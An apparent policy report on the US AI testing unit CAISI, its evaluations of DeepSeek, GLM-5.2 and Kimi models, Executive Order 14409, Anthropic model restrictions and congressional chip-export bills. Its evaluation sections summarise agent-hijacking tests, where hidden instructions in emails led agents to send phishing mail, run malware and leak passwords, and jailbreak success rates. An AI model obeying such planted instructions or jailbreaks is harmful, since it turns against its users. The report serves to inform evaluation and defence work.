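The unit that tests AI models for the US government has no statutory basis, unlike the outbound investment programme. Commerce created it under Biden as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) under Trump. By October 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It has signed up more American developers under Trump than under Biden, but it has also lost several directors and much of its freedom to publish.

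### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

Biden's officials announced the institute in November 2023, during a British summit on AI safety, and placed it in NIST, the Commerce Department's standards laboratory. Axios traces it to the AI safety order Biden had signed days earlier. That order did not name the institute, so Trump did not abolish it when he revoked the order in January 2025.

The institute could not compel companies to hand over models, but in August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it access to major new models before and after release. The institute tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 with its British counterpart and published the results that November and December.

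The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025. The next month Wired reported that NIST had told the institute's outside research partners to drop "AI safety" and "AI fairness" from their tasks and work on reducing "ideological bias". On 3 June Lutnick announced the name CAISI and a new list of duties, which compare with the old ones as follows:

| Subject | AI Safety Institute | CAISI |
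|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Advance the science of AI safety | Help American AI companies innovate and keep their systems secure |
| Risks to study | National security, public safety and individual rights | "Demonstrable" security risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons |
| American developers | Voluntary testing agreements | Voluntary testing agreements, and a single point of contact for industry |
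| Foreign models | No separate task | Assess rivals' models, their spread, hidden flaws and foreign influence |
| Guidance | Voluntary guidelines on safety | Voluntary guidelines on security |
| Work abroad | Build a network of safety institutes | Oppose "burdensome" foreign regulation and promote American standards |

The institute's tests of American models changed less than its stated purpose, because it had already focused on cyber and biological dangers. The main changes to its stated purpose were to add the assessment of foreign models and remove references to rights.

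Congress provided up to $10 million for the institute in 2024. It still gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Trump's officials also kept the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic but renegotiated them to fit Lutnick's instructions and the AI Action Plan. Under these and the May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, CAISI can test models before and after release.

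### The DeepSeek study of September 2025

CAISI's first big report under its new mandate compared three models from DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* describes 19 benchmarks, including private ones that CAISI built with universities and other agencies.

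The American lead varied a good deal by subject. CAISI reprinted many of the scores in December 2025, when it added Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. These are percentages of tasks solved:

| Benchmark | Skill | Best American model tested | DeepSeek V3.1 | Kimi K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Hacking puzzles | 73.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| CVE-Bench | Exploiting software flaws | 66.7 | 36.7 | 50.5 |
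| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing software bugs | 66.7 | 54.8 | 56.2 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 86.9 | 79.3 | 83.8 |
| MMLU-Pro | General knowledge | 90.2 | 89.0 | 89.3 |
| SMT 2025 | Competition mathematics | 91.8 | 86.2 | 93.1 |

DeepSeek was far behind American models in hacking but almost level with them in general knowledge. Two months after the study, Kimi beat every American model in the comparison on one of the mathematics tests.

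The security results were worse for DeepSeek. CAISI tested for agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email. Agents running on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely to follow the hidden instructions than agents running on leading American models. In a simulated office, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' passwords.

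CAISI also tried jailbreaking, which means wording a request so that a model ignores its safety rules. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

CAISI counted how often each model repeated inaccurate or misleading claims of the Chinese Communist Party when asked politically sensitive questions. The DeepSeek models did so about four times as often as the American ones. The rates were fairly low. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) gives 5% of V3.1's answers in English and 12% in Chinese, compared with 2–3% for the American models. When CAISI ran a larger set of questions, Kimi agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. An American company using these models in English would therefore see far fewer of these claims than someone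 using them in Chinese.

### Tests of Chinese models in 2026

In May 2026 CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek's new V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models. To combine results from different benchmarks, it used a method that psychologists developed for exams. Each model *i* gets an ability score θᵢ, each task *j* gets a difficulty score δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task is:

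pᵢⱼ = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

A computer finds the scores that best fit all the results. Solving a hard task therefore says more about a model than solving an easy one. CAISI then converts ability to a scale on which 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds on a given task were higher by a factor of:

10^(460 ÷ 400) ≈ 14

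On a task that V4 Pro had an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

DeepSeek's own tests had put V4 Pro only about two months behind. CAISI attributed the difference to the choice of benchmarks. V4 Pro did well on public tests, but on PortBench, a programming test that CAISI keeps private, it scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78%. Epoch AI independently estimated an average gap of seven months, which makes CAISI's figure more believable than DeepSeek's.

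The next Chinese model that CAISI tested, GLM-5.2, did better on security. BIS had put its developer, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), on the Entity List in January 2025. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model's overall ability as similar to that of an American model released six months earlier, and its hacking ability as similar to that of one released four months earlier. None of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks worked on it. Against attacks that CAISI's software tailored to it, it lasted longer than other open-weight models (which anyone can download) but not as long as closed American ones. Chinese models are therefore probably not inherently as vulnerable to hijacking as DeepSeek's were in 2025. But GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, and it never refused to help in ten exercises on exploiting software flaws.

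In July CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in the short time between its launch and the planned release of its weights. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that it scored 32.2%, compared with an average of 76.2% for the best American models. The joint report, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), also describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, so it could already attack small, badly defended networks by itself.

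### Objections to the evaluations

Lutnick presented the DeepSeek study as proof that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". Eric Hartford, who develops open-weight models, called the study a political attack in October 2025 and noted that CAISI had found no backdoor or spyware in DeepSeek's models. That is a fair criticism of Lutnick's remarks, but it does not refute the hijacking results, because a model can be easy to hijack without containing anything malicious.

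CAISI's cost comparison is open to a different objection, because it used a smaller and cheaper American model than the ones behind CAISI's headline results on ability. CAISI said that this model did the same work as DeepSeek's best model for 35% less, and Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies the American model as GPT-5 mini. A buyer could not have had GPT-5's performance at that price, but the comparison was still reasonable for a buyer who only needed DeepSeek's level of performance.

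CAISI also used different set-ups for Chinese and American models. It downloaded GLM-5.2's weights and ran them on its own servers, but it tested the closed American models through their makers' services, which can add filters. It acknowledged that testing GLM-5.2 through Z.ai's service might have given different results, especially on safeguards. The results may therefore not reflect what users of a Chinese company's app would see, but CAISI's set-up was more realistic for the many businesses that download the weights.

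The gap in hacking scores between the closed American models and open-weight ones is larger than the gap in what an attacker can use. CAISI and the UK institute tested the closed models with some safeguards switched off, to measure the most they could do. An ordinary customer gets less help from those models, whereas anyone can strip the safeguards from an open-weight one. The testers also acknowledged that Kimi K3's overall cyber rating was less certain because it came from a single benchmark of 41 tasks.

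CAISI's later reports are better on some of these points. For V4 Pro, CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, and it reported that the model was cheaper than the nearest American equivalent on five of seven tests. That cost result reversed its 2025 finding and gave little support to Lutnick's argument. Outsiders still cannot check the private tests, but publishing them would let developers train models on the answers.

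### Executive Order 14409

In June 2026 Trump gave the main decisions on testing American models to other agencies. Executive Order 14409, issued on 2 June, covers computer security and doesn't mention China or CAISI. Trump told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency to create a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director decides which models are dangerous enough to count as "covered frontier models". Commerce is only consulted, through NIST.

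The order also created a voluntary framework with these steps:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building counts as a covered frontier model.
2. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before "other trusted partners" get it.
3. The developer and the government together choose those partners, such as operators of power grids or banks, so that they can repair their systems early.

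The 30 days therefore end when the chosen partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. Trump also declared that this part of the order did not authorise a mandatory licence for new models.

The order's wording followed a long argument inside the administration. Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser, had suggested that the government approve AI models the way it approves medicines, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*. An earlier draft reportedly gave the government 90 days with each model. CSIS calls the final version timid. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that it still gives the government a better foundation for reviewing models than Biden's 2023 order did, because it creates a test for when a model has become dangerous. Biden's order relied on the amount of computing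 used in training, which is easy to measure but a poor guide to what a model can do.

The order also put the Treasury in charge of a clearinghouse where companies and agencies coordinate finding and fixing software flaws. This shifted some influence over AI testing from Commerce to Bessent, five months before he quarrelled with Lutnick over Megaspeed. The NSA's role changed less, since Biden had already asked it for classified cyber tests in 2024, but its power to decide which models are covered is new.

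### The order to stop publishing

A week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews of models while agencies implemented the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* names Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of those officials. CAISI was to keep testing models and sharing the results within the government. Some officials complained that Trump had given a new group the work CAISI was already doing.

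Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, asking them to change course. Budd (2026) welcomed the NSA's role but wanted CAISI to work with it and to publish "to the extent possible". He defended CAISI partly by citing its work on China, saying that its DeepSeek research helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models.

CAISI published again after Budd's letter, releasing its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 17 July (CAISI, 2026) and its results for Kimi K3 six days later. Both models are Chinese, so officials may have made an exception for reports on foreign rivals. But in August members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped, and in November ABC News described the unit as no longer publishing its research.

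### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

On 12 June 2026, ten days after Trump disclaimed any licensing of AI models, the Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Mythos was the company's most capable model, and Fable was the version it had released to the public that week with extra safeguards. Commerce acted by letter under its export control powers, and the Brennan Center (2026) describes the result as a "chaotic federal ban on foreigners" using Fable.

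The rule applied to foreigners, but it led to Fable's withdrawal for everyone because a company with millions of users can't easily check their nationality. American export law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner as an export even inside the United States. The legal theory was also contestable, since BIS had held since 2009 that a customer who uses a computer remotely receives no export. Someone who types questions to Fable is in a similar position, because the model stays on the company's servers.

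Officials allowed a limited return of the Mythos models in late June, according to eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI*. Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* reports that the government lifted its restrictions on Fable on 30 June and that the model was available worldwide again the next day. Anthropic had let the government test its models since 2024, but taking part in voluntary testing evidently did not protect it from action by another office in the same department.

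The case soon affected OpenAI. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government, and said officials had asked it to begin with a limited release. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". On 8 July the administration approved a broad release.

### Whether this amounts to licensing

The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the framework is voluntary in name only, because after what happened to Anthropic, no developer could safely refuse a government request. The left-leaning think tank adds that a president could use this secret power to favour friendly companies, and notes that the administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over its Pentagon contract.

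Like Trump's usual critics, *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning technology think tank Foundation for American Innovation, describes the order as creating a mandatory system of advance approval.

"Licensing" may not be the right word. No law punished OpenAI for going ahead without approval, and the restriction on Anthropic lasted only 18 days. The Center for American Progress itself accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same. A normal licensing system also has published standards, deadlines and a way to appeal. In June and July, developers had to wait for permission, which is the main burden of a licence, without any of these protections. Two cases in one month are weak evidence of a permanent system, but they show that the government can hold back a model when it wants to.

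The missing standards might be in the framework. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reports that the administration finished it by 3 August, but that an official would not describe its contents. It was still unpublished in mid-October. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) asks which models the framework covers, who is allowed to read it, and whether a developer that takes part may still share models with foreign governments. The last question matters for Britain, whose testers have relied on the same companies for early access. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two pieces don't independently support the licensing argument.

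### Who runs the testing

CAISI had three directors in 2026, one of them acting. Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic, took over in April and held the job for four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then also became CAISI's acting director, and the Commerce Department said it expected to name a permanent one within weeks, according to Axios' *Trump AI security agency head resigns*. The department had not done so by early November.

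The White House had meanwhile gained more control over CAISI. Lutnick invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage it in about April, so Cairncross was already one of its managers when he told it to stop publishing. In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). A White House official attributed the plan to poor coordination with Commerce. That month Trump also put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of coordinating AI policy across the government.

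Critics fear that the White House could soften or bury findings that embarrass AI companies. Supporters told ABC News that being closer to the president might bring the unit more attention and money. Both could happen, but a testing unit is useful to outsiders mainly because they can trust its results, and trusting them is harder when the unit's managers also promote the industry and outsiders cannot read the reports.

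### What outlasted the change of president

Federal testing for security risks has continued almost without interruption. The agreements with developers are the clearest example, but some smaller projects also continued. In February 2025, weeks after Trump took office, the institute announced a partnership with the testing company Scale AI. The partnership produced its first benchmark, DualChem, in October 2026, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The government chose the subject of the benchmark, which has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale tested about 30 leading models and found that they answered most questions even after identifying the possible danger.

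Testing probably lasted because it is cheap, companies agreed to it, and it serves both presidents' aims. Mythos then gave Trump's officials their own reason to want more testing.

Openness has not lasted in the same way. In 2024 the institute published reports on two American models it had tested before release. Since it was renamed CAISI, the main evaluations it has published are of Chinese models, and the NSA's tests are secret by design. NIST still does some public work on AI testing. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes a platform, announced in July, for grading models on data their developers have not seen. But this does not replace reports on what the most powerful models can do.

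CAISI's status is also less settled than when Biden left office. A commerce secretary can rename it, change its duties or move its staff without asking Congress, though a House committee approved a bill in June 2026 that would establish the center in law.

### How far testing is policy on China

CAISI's reports on Chinese models are a weak part of China policy. CAISI uses them to warn American businesses about security flaws and to inform officials how far behind Chinese developers are, which is some evidence of whether the chip controls work. The reports have no legal effect. CAISI's warnings did not stop Americans from using DeepSeek, and BIS did not add the company to the Entity List. Downloads of DeepSeek's models had already risen by nearly 1,000% between January 2025 and CAISI's study that September.

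Testing American models is mostly domestic policy. Its immediate purpose is to find out whether a model could help someone attack American computers or make a weapon, and that person could be an American criminal or a Chinese spy. The June order would make sense even if China had no AI industry.

The government has a practical reason to test both American and Chinese models and to tell the public what it learns. If an American model is very good at hacking, the government needs to know how soon a Chinese company will release a similar model that anyone can download. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* treats this delay as the time defenders have to prepare. GLM-5.2 matched the hacking skills of a four-month-old American model on some of the British tests and of a seven-month-old one on others. Software companies and hospitals would therefore have roughly four to seven months to repair the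 flaws that a new American model can find.

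## Where Democrats and Republicans in Congress agree

Congress has not written CAISI into law, but it has passed the laws behind most of the other measures against Chinese AI, usually by wide margins. Those margins are weak evidence of agreement, because members were nearly always voting on much larger bills that included the measures. Votes on standalone bills, the sponsors of those bills and the funding Congress provides are more informative. They show that both parties want to keep the best American chips from China, but that until November 2026 Republican leaders were reluctant to force Trump to do so.

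### Votes on the main laws

Three of the four laws below are annual defence bills (NDAAs). The fourth, the CHIPS and Science Act, provided about $53 billion for US chipmaking and barred recipients from expanding advanced chip production in China for ten years. The table counts independents with the Democrats.

| Law | China measure | House vote | Against (R / D) | Senate vote | Against (R / D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
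| 2018 defence act | Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) | 359–54 | 5 / 49 | 87–10 | 2 / 8 |
| 2021 defence act, over Trump's veto | 1260H list | 322–87 | 66 / 20, and one Libertarian | 81–13 | 7 / 6 |
| CHIPS and Science Act, 2022 | Chip subsidies with limits on China | 243–187 | 187 / 0 | 64–33 | 32 / 1 |
| 2026 defence act | COINS Act | 312–112 | 18 / 94 | 77–20 | 2 / 18 |

Democrats did not turn against restricting China between 2018 and 2025, and House Republicans did not oppose it in 2022, although the table could be read that way. In 2022 Republican leaders told their members to vote against the CHIPS Act just after Senate Democrats announced a separate deal on climate and taxes. In 2018 Marco Rubio, then one of the Senate's strongest critics of China, voted against the act containing ECRA because negotiators had dropped a tougher penalty on the Chinese telecoms company ZTE.

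*Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (Kraus, 2026) reports that most federal AI legislation since late 2022 has passed inside the defence bill, and the 2026 act ran to 1,259 pages. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) shows that the fiscal year 2027 versions cover subjects far removed from China, such as organised retail crime and data centres in orbit. A member who votes for such a bill to fund the armed forces also accepts its China measures, but may not have read them.

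Party leaders negotiate the final text of a package and can usually keep out a measure they strongly oppose, so a package vote is some evidence of their views. The COINS Act got through that negotiation with support from both parties. The Office of Senator John Cornyn (2025) published statements from ten senators behind the investment measures, five from each party, including Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader. ECRA also began as a joint bill from Ed Royce, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and Eliot Engel, its senior Democrat.

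Votes on single bills show more agreement than the defence votes do. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 to 22, with 94% of those voting in favour, compared with 74% for the defence act a month earlier. The 42 to 2 committee vote on chip sales that month was just as lopsided. But members risk little by voting for a bill that the Senate may never take up, and the president has no need to veto it.

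Democrats and Republicans also agreed on chips before Democrats had an interest in attacking Trump over them. In January 2025, days after Trump took office, the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat on the House China committee jointly asked his administration to consider restricting Nvidia's H20 chip, which Biden had left unrestricted.

### The bills that would bind a president

By November 2026, members of Congress were pushing for at least four bills on chip exports, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). Three of them were close to being added to the 2027 defence bill. Faisal (2026) summarises their negotiated terms in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, drawing partly on a Bloomberg report.

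| Bill | What it would do | Leading supporters | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIN AI Act | Give American buyers first refusal on restricted chips | Jim Banks (R), Elizabeth Warren (D) | Dropped from the 2026 defence act |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and let Congress review other sales | Brian Mast (R), Banks, Warren | Agreed for the 2027 defence bill |
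| Chip Security Act | Require companies to track exported AI chips | Tom Cotton (R), Bill Huizenga (R), Bill Foster (D), Warren | Agreed for the 2027 defence bill |
| MATCH Act | Press allies to match US controls on chipmaking equipment | Tim Scott (R), Warren | Agreed for the 2027 defence bill |
| Remote Access Security Act | Extend export controls to chips that foreigners use over the internet | Mike Lawler (R) | Passed the House; similar wording is in the AI OVERWATCH Act |

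The Senate included the **GAIN AI Act** in its version of the 2026 defence act. Microsoft and Amazon, both large buyers of Nvidia chips, supported the bill. Nvidia opposed it with the White House's backing, and negotiators removed it from the final act in December 2025. A month later, BIS adopted part of the idea by requiring that H200 exports not delay American orders, but it can remove that condition at any time.

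**AI OVERWATCH Act.** The strictest part of this bill, a ban on Blackwell sales to China, would change the least at first because BIS already refuses those sales by default. The ban would mainly stop Trump from offering the chips in a trade deal. If it took effect in December 2026 and lasted the minimum 18 months, it would end in June 2028, seven months before the next president takes office.

For other advanced chips, including the H200, Congress would get 30 days to block a licence. It has a similar power over arms sales, which it can stop only by passing a resolution that the president may veto. If the chip review works the same way, a president could approve H200 sales with the support of just over a third of one chamber.

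**Chip Security Act.** The Commerce Department would have to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. One way to check a location is to time a chip's replies to a trusted server. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a reply sets a maximum distance:

distance ≤ 200,000 km/s × round-trip time ÷ 2

A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 4 milliseconds must be within 400 kilometres of it. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would need at least 26 milliseconds. The test is better at confirming that a chip is where it should be than at finding a missing one, because a slow reply may just mean a poor connection and a smuggler can disconnect the chip.

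Nvidia argued in 2025 against building tracking or shut-off features into its chips, saying that hackers could exploit them and foreign customers would stop trusting American hardware. The concern about trust had some basis, since Beijing had just summoned the company over suspected tracking in its H20 chip. But Nvidia has since developed software, Fleet Intelligence, to help detect smuggled chips. According to Faisal, Nvidia said in late November 2026 that specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to use it. This makes it harder for Nvidia to argue that tracking is unworkable, though it would be easier for Nvidia to drop its own policy than to get out of a legal requirement.

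The MATCH Act would give allies 150 days to match US controls on chipmaking equipment. The original text would have banned companies such as ASML from servicing restricted machines in China, but negotiators replaced the ban with a requirement to get US permission. Servicing matters because lithography machines need regular maintenance and spare parts. ASML, a Dutch company, expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China, so the Dutch government has a strong reason to resist tighter controls.

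The **Remote Access Security Act** would let BIS regulate the rental of computing power, not just the chips covered by its November rule. That would give the aim Biden and Trump shared a firmer legal basis than either president had.

Bills to establish the government's AI testing unit in law have had sponsors from both parties, but Congress has not treated them as urgent. In 2024 the Senate Commerce Committee approved one led by Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Todd Young, a Republican, and the House Science Committee approved another. Both lapsed when that Congress ended. The House committee bill of June 2026 had not become law by early December.

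### The 2027 defence bill

In July 2026, four months before the Megaspeed scandal, members moved to add the three bills to the 2027 defence bill. The Chinese government called the bills a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill (Cooper and Burke 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*).

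The scandal then won over party leaders. House Speaker Mike Johnson said on 12 November that consensus on limiting chip exports was growing. On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, supported the chip bills for the first time, according to Politico, quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). His committee oversees export controls, and Faisal reports that he was the last lawmaker whose approval the bills needed. Negotiators were expected to release the final text within days, but neither chamber had yet voted on it.

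Trump could veto the defence bill over the chip measures, but Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) suggests he may have to bargain instead. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than six decades, and The Star's *Trump signs defence bill restricting investment in Chinese tech, military firms* (2025) calls it one of the few bills considered "must-pass". When Trump vetoed one in December 2020, more than 100 House Republicans voted to override him. But he was then a few weeks from leaving office, whereas in December 2026 he has two years left to punish members who defy him.

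### Money for the Bureau of Industry and Security

Congress has been less willing to provide funding than votes. BIS received $191 million in fiscal year 2024. Biden requested $223 million for 2025, but Congress kept the budget flat. Trump requested $303 million for 2026, and Congress provided $235 million, an increase of 23%.

Both presidents wanted more funding for export controls than Congress was willing to provide. The 2026 increase still shows real support, since Congress cut other agencies' budgets at the same time. But BIS would need staff to write the tracking rules, check the results and prepare licences for congressional review, and a new statute does not by itself fund them. If the budget does not grow with these duties, Congress could make the chip controls stricter in law while leaving inspectors less time for each case.

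### The House report on Chinese AI models

The chip bills restrict exports from the United States but do not address Chinese models that Americans download. Two Republican chairmen, John Moolenaar of the China committee and Andrew Garbarino of the Homeland Security Committee, examined those models in a report released on 20 November 2026, titled *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (House Select Committee on China, *Joint Investigation Report*, 2026). Lutnick had earlier used the word "addicted" to defend selling American chips to China.

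The committees spent seven months studying open-weight models. They requested documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor. They found that American companies already widely use Chinese models because the models are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best American ones, and that no American open-weight model matches them on price and performance. They also concluded that much of China's apparent progress came from copying the outputs of American models.

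In their foreword, published by the House Homeland Security Committee, the chairmen compared these models to Huawei's telecoms equipment, which Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove. They argued, fairly, that an AI model is harder to trace, because a company can modify it, rename it and build it into another product. The comparison is weaker on dependence, because a downloaded model keeps working even if its developer cuts off support, and a company can often switch to another model without replacing any hardware.

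The chairmen's security argument is more worrying. They cited an American developer's finding that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Removing such a model's safeguards costs only a few thousand dollars. But banning American companies from using it would do little to stop foreign hackers from doing so.

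The Record reported that the chairmen want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and build up American alternatives. Only Republicans issued the report, which is weak evidence of a partisan split because the majority runs House committees. In June 2025, Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the China committee's senior Democrat, had jointly proposed keeping Chinese AI out of federal agencies. The harder question for both parties is how far to restrict private companies, many of which would have to pay more for an American model.

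### Where agreement breaks down

The senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee expressed similar views when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified on 3 December. Scott, the Republican, said that on national security "we are of one mind" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Warren, the Democrat, said she had not met a single American in either party who wanted China's military to use American AI.

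They differed over who was to blame. Scott asked whether companies could be trusted with sensitive technology, and did not mention Trump in his opening statement. Warren asked why the government had let Huang put profit first, and accused his friends in the Trump administration of selling out the country. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reports that Democrats had made a similar case in September, when Schumer, Warren and Andy Kim held a news conference about Trump's meeting with Xi Jinping.

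Republican deference to Trump has delayed legislation more than it has changed members' opinions. When the House committee took up the AI OVERWATCH Act in January 2026, David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, endorsed a social media post that blamed the bill on "Never Trumpers" and former Democratic officials. Nearly every Republican on the committee voted for it anyway. But more than ten months passed before Scott agreed to put it in the defence bill, and BIS approved hundreds of thousands of chips for China in the meantime.

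The scandal has weakened this deference. Katie Britt, a Republican, called Huang's support for selling older chips to China "totally unacceptable" (Mollman and Feldman 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). The committee also authorised a subpoena for Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, if he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December. Trump still supports Huang and phoned him twice during Huang's short absence from Nvidia.

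A White House spokesman said after the hearing that the administration had always wanted America's "most advanced chips" to go to American companies. That position is compatible with banning Blackwell sales to China while continuing to sell the H200. The disagreement between Trump and many Republicans in Congress is over H200 sales.

Lobbying has also slowed the bills. Nvidia and AMD asked the White House in 2026 to remove or soften the chip provisions, according to *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026). Banks told Huang at the hearing that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight his earlier bill, then asked, "and now you're saying you're for it?" Some conservatives still side with the industry. Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman, argued in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) that lawmakers should protect American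 technology without harming the AI chip industry.

The industry is divided, as Microsoft's and Amazon's support for the GAIN AI Act showed. Cloud companies benefit when Nvidia has to serve American customers first, while Nvidia benefits from having more buyers. Members of Congress can therefore find a respectable business argument for voting either way.

Republicans who favour tough controls on China also disagree about controls on other countries. In April 2025 seven Republican senators, including Pete Ricketts, asked Lutnick to withdraw Biden's AI Diffusion Rule because they thought its limits would drive other countries to Chinese suppliers. Ricketts has since been one of Huang's harshest critics and has pressed Commerce to blacklist Megaspeed. He wants to deny chips to China but sell them widely elsewhere, and Trump's officials say they want the same.

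Democrats have been more united on chip sales since Trump began approving them. They are divided mainly over domestic AI policy. Warren used the hearing to call for limits on AI development in general, which many Republicans and some Democrats oppose, but she said people could support the export bills without sharing that view.

### The next Congress and public opinion

Any bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to start again with the members elected in November 2026. This deadline makes adding these bills to the defence bill much more attractive than seeking separate votes. Because Scott and Warren both support the bills, the Banking Committee's position on them does not depend on which party holds the Senate.

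Voters are probably not the main reason the parties in Congress agree. The Pew Research Center found in spring 2025 that 33% of Americans called China an enemy, down from 42% a year earlier. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs found that 53% wanted friendly cooperation and engagement with China in 2025, up from 40% in 2024. Democrats and independents accounted for most of that change, while most Republicans still preferred to limit China's power.

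These questions are about China in general, and someone can favour cooperation while opposing the sale of advanced chips. Still, Democratic politicians have become more vocal about restricting chip sales while their voters have become friendlier to China. Republican politicians answer to voters who are more suspicious of China but also more loyal to a president who wants to sell it chips.

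## What predicts that a measure will survive a new president

Cross-party support, the usual explanation for why measures against Chinese AI last, did not stop Trump from allowing sales of the H200 chip to China. Political scientists have measured how long American orders, laws, programmes and agencies survive, and their results suggest several other predictors. But these predictors do no better for the handovers of 2021 and 2025 than guessing that every measure will last.

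### Research on how long policies last

Thrower (2017), in *To Revoke or Not Revoke?*, examined the executive orders that presidents revoked between 1937 and 2013. She used survival analysis, a statistical method, to estimate how an order's risk of being revoked depended on various factors. Orders lasted longer if the president issued them while in conflict with Congress. In *Executive Order Formation and the Duration of Policy*, she attributes this to their higher quality and the broader consensus behind them.

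According to *Thrower 2017 AJPS- To Revoke or Not Revoke*, Knowt's study notes on the article, the risk of revocation was 20% lower for orders issued under divided government, when the president's opponents control at least one house of Congress. It was 30% lower for orders based on recent statutes and 24% lower for orders on foreign policy.

Most executive orders are never revoked. *Between Two Fires*, a manuscript on executive orders, reports that presidents later altered half of the orders issued between 1949 and 2013 and revoked 31%. They made fewer changes when they faced a hostile Congress or high public disapproval. Thrower (2025) writes in *Trump’s executive orders can make change* that presidents are especially likely to revoke orders in their first year, and she considers laws and regulations more durable than orders.

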